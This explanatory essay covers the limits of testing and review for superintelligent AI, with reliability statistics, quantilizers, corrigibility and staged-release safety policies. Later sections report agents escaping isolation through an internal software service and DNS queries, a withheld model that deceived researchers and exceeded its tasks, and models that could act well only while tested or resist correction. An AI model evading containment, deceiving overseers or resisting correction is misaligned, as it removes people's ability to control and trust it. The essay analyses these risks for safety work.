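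In aviation, people sometimes demand far more reliability than testing can practically confirm. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one such computer would expect to wait about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

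An AI company could run far more copies than that, and a million would cut the wait to about 14 months. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that when computing becomes cheap enough for very long tests, people have to worry more about whether the test is trustworthy, including whether it detects failures correctly. For example, if the damage from a drug plan takes fifteen years to appear, a million copies could write plans for a year without anybody noticing a failure.

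The formula also assumes that the system will meet the same kinds of situation after the test as during it. A superintelligence that searches for unusual plans, or that can tell when somebody is testing it, would break that assumption.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't remove the difficulty, because frequent faults show up first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also mention a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. An ordinary user can ignore such a fault, but a searcher who knows where to look could trigger it right away.

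People can estimate how often users will run into bugs that nobody has seen, without knowing how many such bugs there are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) does this by dividing the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of times users have met any bug. If users have reported bugs 200 times, and three of the bugs came up only once, about 1.5% of future reports should concern a bug that nobody has seen. On average this estimate is slightly too high, which is safer than too low. But it too applies to users who run into bugs by chance.

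### What more computing power buys

A superintelligence might have far more computing power than its reviewers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what extra computing does for fuzzers, the programs that test software with random files. They used two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs. Each additional bug cost exponentially more. Doubling the number of machines might reveal one more bug in the same time, and finding another after that would mean doubling the number again. (They did not actually run more machines. They took the records of ordinary runs and divided the times, which assumes that the machines share everything they learn at no cost.)

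This is because some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one random file in 1,000 triggers the easiest bug, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Testing twice as many files would then find about one more bug.

In their example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. An attacker with 100 times as many machines again, 250 million, would find at most about five that Google had missed. An attacker with only twice Google's 2.5 million would find about 0.75 on average. (The paper puts the chance of finding one at about 15%, which seems to leave out a factor of five.)

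This is partly reassuring, because a million times more computing power is only about 20 doublings. If each doubling reveals one flaw, a searcher with that much power would find only about 20 more than the reviewers did, though one of those might be enough to cause a disaster. Extra computing also greatly raises the chance of finding a particular flaw that was just out of the reviewers' reach. If their search had a 1% chance of finding it, a search 100 times as large has a 63% chance.

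The result also applies only to doing more of the same kind of search. Böhme and Falk conclude that people need smarter fuzzers, and one expert they quote says that better methods can reduce the cost "by orders of magnitude". For example, Mythos Preview found an FFmpeg bug that years of fuzzing had missed.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) supports the same conclusion with more recent evidence. Seven AI models searched the same 12 targets. The best found 116 different bugs and the worst found four, and the number of functions a model inspected was almost unrelated to the number of bugs it found. A reviewer can therefore use past results to predict roughly what ten times more searching would find, but has no similar rule for predicting what a much better searcher would find.

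### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the company, instead of counting flaws, argues that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this number is only the risk if the argument is sound. The total risk is an average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is unsound, weighted by how likely each case is.

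If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The real risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the company's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the company refined its argument until the stated risk was one in a billion, the real risk would hardly change, but halving the chance of a mistake would roughly halve it.

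According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant is far larger, so the figure is almost useless for estimating the total risk.

How often are careful arguments wrong? Ord and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence:

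| What researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Medical papers that journals retracted | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Estimated retractions if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses when hospital staff gave drugs | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
| Real-world spreadsheets with errors | About 88% |

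These rates measure very different things. Most of the flawed statistics were rounding or copying mistakes, which needn't affect a paper's conclusions. But journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody has noticed, so the retraction rate is more like a minimum for the share of papers with flaws. Ord and colleagues think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw would be optimistic for many arguments.

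They also describe a mistake in an important safety argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State started up, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but if it hadn't survived, nobody would be here to observe that. Once they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower. So a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the formula has to include a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong.

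That estimate is the hardest part. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. For an alignment proposal, it depends on whether the system would reach the flaw and what it would do then. The 1% is also uncertain, and probably too low. In the contest about the diamond in the vault, the judges later found a counterexample to every family of prize-winning proposals, although those were early ideas that nobody had called finished.

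One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A company that builds a superintelligence can't give the same reply, because people can describe in some detail how a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe.

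A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. In the main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, the first argument is that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and natural ones would then have stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that were wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the company's case, if two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. But if both rely on the same assumption, and it has a 0.5% chance of being false, the risk is still at least one in 2,000.

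### Planting flaws to measure reviewers

A company could replace some of these guesses with measurements by planting flaws. Suppose it hides 20 flaws in a copy of its proposal and the reviewers catch 15, or 75%. If they also find nine flaws that nobody planted, there were probably about 12 of those, so about three remain.

The *British Medical Journal* once sent about 600 of its reviewers papers that each contained nine major planted errors. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in at least one of the papers and hardly more in the others, according to *Keep calm and carry on* and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Nearly a quarter found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. In another study, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*,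 68% of reviewers didn't notice that a made-up paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Reviewers of an alignment proposal would presumably take more time, but a company shouldn't assume that they catch most flaws until it has checked.

Once the company has measured the catch rate, it can estimate the chance that an approved proposal still has a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a proposal contains one serious flaw, and reviewers who catch 75% of such flaws find nothing. There is still a 20% chance that the proposal has the flaw. To bring that down to 1%, the reviewers would have to catch about 99% of such flaws. To show that they do, the company would have to plant about 300 flaws and the reviewers would have to catch every one, because reviewers who missed one flaw in a hundred would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

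Badly planted flaws give misleading results. In a first attempt described in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), the researchers added sentences that named each flaw, and their program, which searched for those same phrases, caught 100%. In a small trial reported in *CrossAudit* (2026), an AI reviewer also rejected all ten samples that contained no planted defects, so a high catch rate there would have meant little. In *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers planted realistic flaws in published experiment designs and then took the sensible precaution of asking people who had seen both the original and altered designs whether each flaw was real and important.

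Even when people plant flaws well, they can only plant the kinds they can think of. If doctors plant the flaws, the test can't include a mechanism that no doctor knows about, so the ten invisible flaws would still go undetected.

Better records would help with some of the other numbers. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that people had "proved" turned out to be false. Such data would give a reviewer a starting estimate of the chance that an argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having one team argue for safety while another argues for danger. They also suggest checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. The medicine company could test its argument long before any liver failed by comparing its predictions about mild side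 effects with what happens to patients.

The company could also ask a more capable AI to plant the flaws. It would then learn how often its doctors miss flaws that they could not have invented. But it would have to trust the AI to plant the best flaws it could and to list them all.

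## Choosing a design that tolerates a missed flaw

The company can't show that no flaw remains, however well it measures its reviewers, but it can choose a design in which a missed flaw would do less harm. If its safety argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, a design that cuts the risk of catastrophe in that case from 10% to 1% lowers the total risk from about one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, even if the reviewers find nothing new. The company would need an argument that the design reduces the risk that much, and that argument could be wrong too.

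### Not depending on outwitting the system

Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that designers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. For example, if a company doesn't want its AI to go on the internet, the designers should ask why the AI would look for a way online before disconnecting its computers. Otherwise the design works only if people are better at closing connections than the AI is at finding them.

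In his 2017 wiki page *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky applies this to every kind of safeguard. Before adding one, designers should ask how to keep it from making the AI their opponent. With an off switch, for example, they should first work out how to build an agent that doesn't mind people pressing it.

The medicine proposal breaks this principle even though nobody at the company thinks of the superintelligence as an enemy. Training searches for plans that the scoring program rates highly, and the company relies on that search never finding a bad plan that the program rates highly. The company also relies on the doctors to catch bad plans, but they would approve a bad plan that is persuasive as easily as a good one.

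Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to follow the principle. Designers can align the AI well enough in an area that they don't mind what it finds there, or they can keep it from searching that area. The company could take the second option with the wording of its plans by having the superintelligence output only a molecule and a dose, which a simple program would put into a standard form. The doctors would never read a sentence that the superintelligence had chosen, so the company wouldn't need to know whether the superintelligence would try to persuade them.

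The hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is an example of what can go wrong when a design depends on containment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. The agents used files on an internal service for installing software as a message board, and reached the internet through the same service.

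The main objection to the principle is that it requires the alignment that the reviewer is trying to establish. A reviewer who could be sure that a system wasn't looking for loopholes would have little left to review. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm while it trains and tests a model, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

Designers can often leave out a search for ways around the safeguards without aligning the system that would have run it. Each part of the system must either be too weak to beat the checks on it or not be trying to, and the weak parts don't have to be aligned. Arbital also recommends a second line of defence, in which such a search would find nothing if it did run. So a company can still disconnect its computers, as long as its safety argument doesn't depend on that. A reviewer can test for this dependence by imagining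 that the system has got past a safeguard and asking what it would do next.

This reply works best for narrow jobs. A system that designs molecules needs a lot of information about livers but little about doctors. A system that does alignment research has to reason about how people supervise AI, and it's hard to see how its designers could leave that out.

### Picking at random from the best ordinary plans

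A system can also reach a flaw just by searching very hard, so another option is to weaken the search. Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash. If it maximises its winnings, it will cause the crash whenever that makes the most money. A quantilizer instead starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those people would take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

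Suppose the ordinary actions are a million plans of the kind doctors write, and exactly one would be a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 plans with the highest scores and picks one of them at random. In the worst case, the scoring program overrates the disastrous plan and ranks it first. The quantilizer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it, while a maximiser would certainly pick it.

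The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Picking from the best fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so:

Expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

With a one-in-a-million risk of disaster to begin with, this gives:

(1/0.01) × 0.000001 = 0.0001

This limit holds whatever is wrong with the scoring program, so the reviewers don't have to find the flaw in it. The company could get a similar guarantee from a model that imitates doctors. The model would write 100 plans, and the company would submit the one with the highest score. The chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most 100 in a million, which is again one in 10,000. This assumes the model writes disastrous plans no more often than doctors do.

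The post *when to use quantilization* explains that the original guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make things worse. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans would save 100 lives and another 1% would kill 100 people, and the score measures neither effect. The average hidden harm is then zero, so the guarantee's limit, a hundred times that average, is also zero. But if the lethal plans happen to have the highest scores, every plan the quantilizer picks will kill 100 people. The company could count only the deaths, which average one per ordinary plan, but the limit would then be 100 deaths per plan, which is correct but not much use.

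The ordinary plans also have to be safe. According to the post, people may forget to include some failures in a score, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. But doctors might often cause the late liver damage without knowing it. If one ordinary plan in 200 causes it, the limit for the quantilizer is 50%. The company can't find out how safe its doctors' plans are by asking the doctors, though decades of patient records would help.

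The limit also applies to each choice separately. If the quantilizer picks 10,000 plans and each has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

The most common complaint about quantilizers is that the factor of 1/q limits good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose one ordinary plan in a billion would cure some disease. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of picking it. For an even chance, q would have to be as small as two in a billion. The formula's upper limit on the risk of disaster would then be 500, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

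*explained simply quantilizers* replies that people can adjust q to the risk they are willing to take, although it also says quantilizers are only theoretical so far. This reply is reasonable for the many jobs where the best of a hundred ordinary attempts would be good enough. But the medicine company wanted a superintelligence because it hoped for drugs that almost no doctor would think of, and a quantilizer can't offer both those drugs and a useful guarantee.

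### Letting the system help with repairs

A quantilizer limits the harm from a flaw but doesn't remove the flaw. Christiano has argued that a system that is even roughly correctable would help people repair it. An agent with slightly wrong goals would normally want its successors to have the same goals, so the error would persist. But an agent that wants to do what its overseers want, and knows it understands their wishes only roughly, can work out that they would prefer it to understand them better. It would then tell them about its mistakes and help them build a more accurate successor.

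People call this a basin of attraction, by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom wherever it is released. Suppose the first version of a system has 100 flaws, and each version helps people remove half of the remaining flaws before they build the next. After seven rounds, less than one flaw remains on average. But if each new version also introduces ten flaws, the number settles at about 20. To get close to zero, people would have to remove flaws much faster than new versions introduce them.

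If Christiano is right, the reviewer's job becomes much easier. The reviewer would only have to show that the system really accepts correction and won't do anything irreversible before people have corrected it, rather than that the proposal has no flaws. The capability gap would even help, because the system could report flaws no reviewer would find.

Yudkowsky disputes this in "AGI Ruin". He argues that correctability is unnatural for a system that pursues goals, because such a system would achieve less of almost any goal if people switched it off or gave it a different one. The better it became at pursuing its goal, the more reasons it would find to avoid correction. A small error would then grow instead of shrinking. The long history of failed designs for a shutdown button gives this argument some support.

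Christiano's supporters can reply that those designs mostly started with an agent that wanted something else and then tried to make it accept shutdown. In his version, the agent wants to help its overseers, so accepting their corrections is part of its goal. The disagreement is then about whether training can produce such an agent, and whether the agent would keep that goal as it became much more capable. Nobody has settled either question, and the second is hard to test on weaker systems.

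To repair itself, an AI also has to do more than tolerate its safeguards. Arbital recommends aiming first for tolerance, because making an AI enthusiastic about its safeguards raises harder problems of exact alignment. But if the AI rewrites its own code or builds other agents, it needs a positive reason to keep the safeguards in that code. An indifferent AI would tend to leave them out of the next version, much as an indifferent agent lets its shutdown button decay.

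A company could look for signs of a basin by planting faults in a model. For example, it could train the model to favour one supplier's compounds and see whether the model reports this unprompted. If each new version reported a larger share of such faults, that would be some evidence that errors shrink. But it would be weak evidence about the worst case, because a system with bad aims could report every planted fault and keep quiet about its aims.

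### Releasing a system in stages

If people can't rely on any of these designs, they can still limit how much a system can do until they have seen it work. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 100 within a few days. If a company gives the drug to a million people at once, about 10,000 are harmed. If the company starts with 300 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one is harmed, and on average only three are harmed before the company stops.

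AI companies have begun to make rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into three stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
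| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, programs that block dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, programs that block dangerous requests, investigations afterwards |

OpenAI wants these protections to overlap, so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. The overlap helps to the extent that the protections fail for different reasons, as with independent proof checkers.

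The research stage has the clearest stopping rules. OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access. If one reaches the internet anyway, the monitoring system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models also stop producing output. To find gaps in the isolated environment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of it.

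One gap came to light on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a training task sent questions to an external chatbot through the service that translates internet names into addresses. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

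The 35 seconds start at the instruction to halt. If people spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. The automatic pause removes that delay, but only when the monitors detect that something has gone wrong.

The reviews have also kept at least one model from the public. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) writes that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Soares expected developers to catch noticeable flaws like these.

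It is less clear how good an argument a model needs to pass. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be as rigorous as the safety cases used for aircraft and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that standard as "an aspirational north star".

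### What a delay gains

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the development of AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announces that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the reason for the delay is a higher standard of alignment and security, and no incident caused it.

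Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend its training delay if necessary. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees could check whether the company keeps to the 14-day wait. The promise to stop altogether would be harder to check, unless Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind.

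The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

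The 14-day wait gains more time if Anthropic keeps using it, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes a longer, legally required wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these estimates are very uncertain.

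They also measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Reviewers of Anthropic's next model get the full six weeks, whatever happens to the rest of the field, but six weeks may not be enough. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and now needed its computers for the later phases of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay.

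Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. A company that releases its systems in stages relies on much the same assumption, because it uses a system's good behaviour at one stage as evidence about the next.

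### Flaws that get through every stage

Repeated reviews can let a flawed system through. Suppose a review catches 75% of seriously flawed models, and each time a model fails, the company patches it without removing the underlying flaw and resubmits it. If each review is an independent chance to catch the flaw, the model has a 76% chance of passing within five attempts. A company should therefore decide in advance how many failures it will accept before it goes back to the design. A failed review also doesn't show the developers how to fix the problem, and they may be under pressure to release before their competitors.

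Some flaws have no effect until the last stage. A model that staff use for office work may never get a chance to seize power, and results from an earlier stage may not hold for a more capable model. A model that recognises which stage it is in could also behave well until the restrictions end.

Other flaws cause harm too quickly for a stopping rule to help. The rule limits the harm only if people or monitors notice the problem while they can still undo it, and a model can send someone dangerous information in far less than 35 seconds.

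The late liver damage appears too slowly for a staged release to catch it. The company could give a new drug to 300 patients, then to 10,000, then to a million, and wait a year between stages. Nobody would fall ill from the drug during these stages, and by the time the first patients did, the million would have been taking it for more than a decade. To catch the damage in the first group, the company would have to wait fifteen years before starting the second. Amodei calls a delay of six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.
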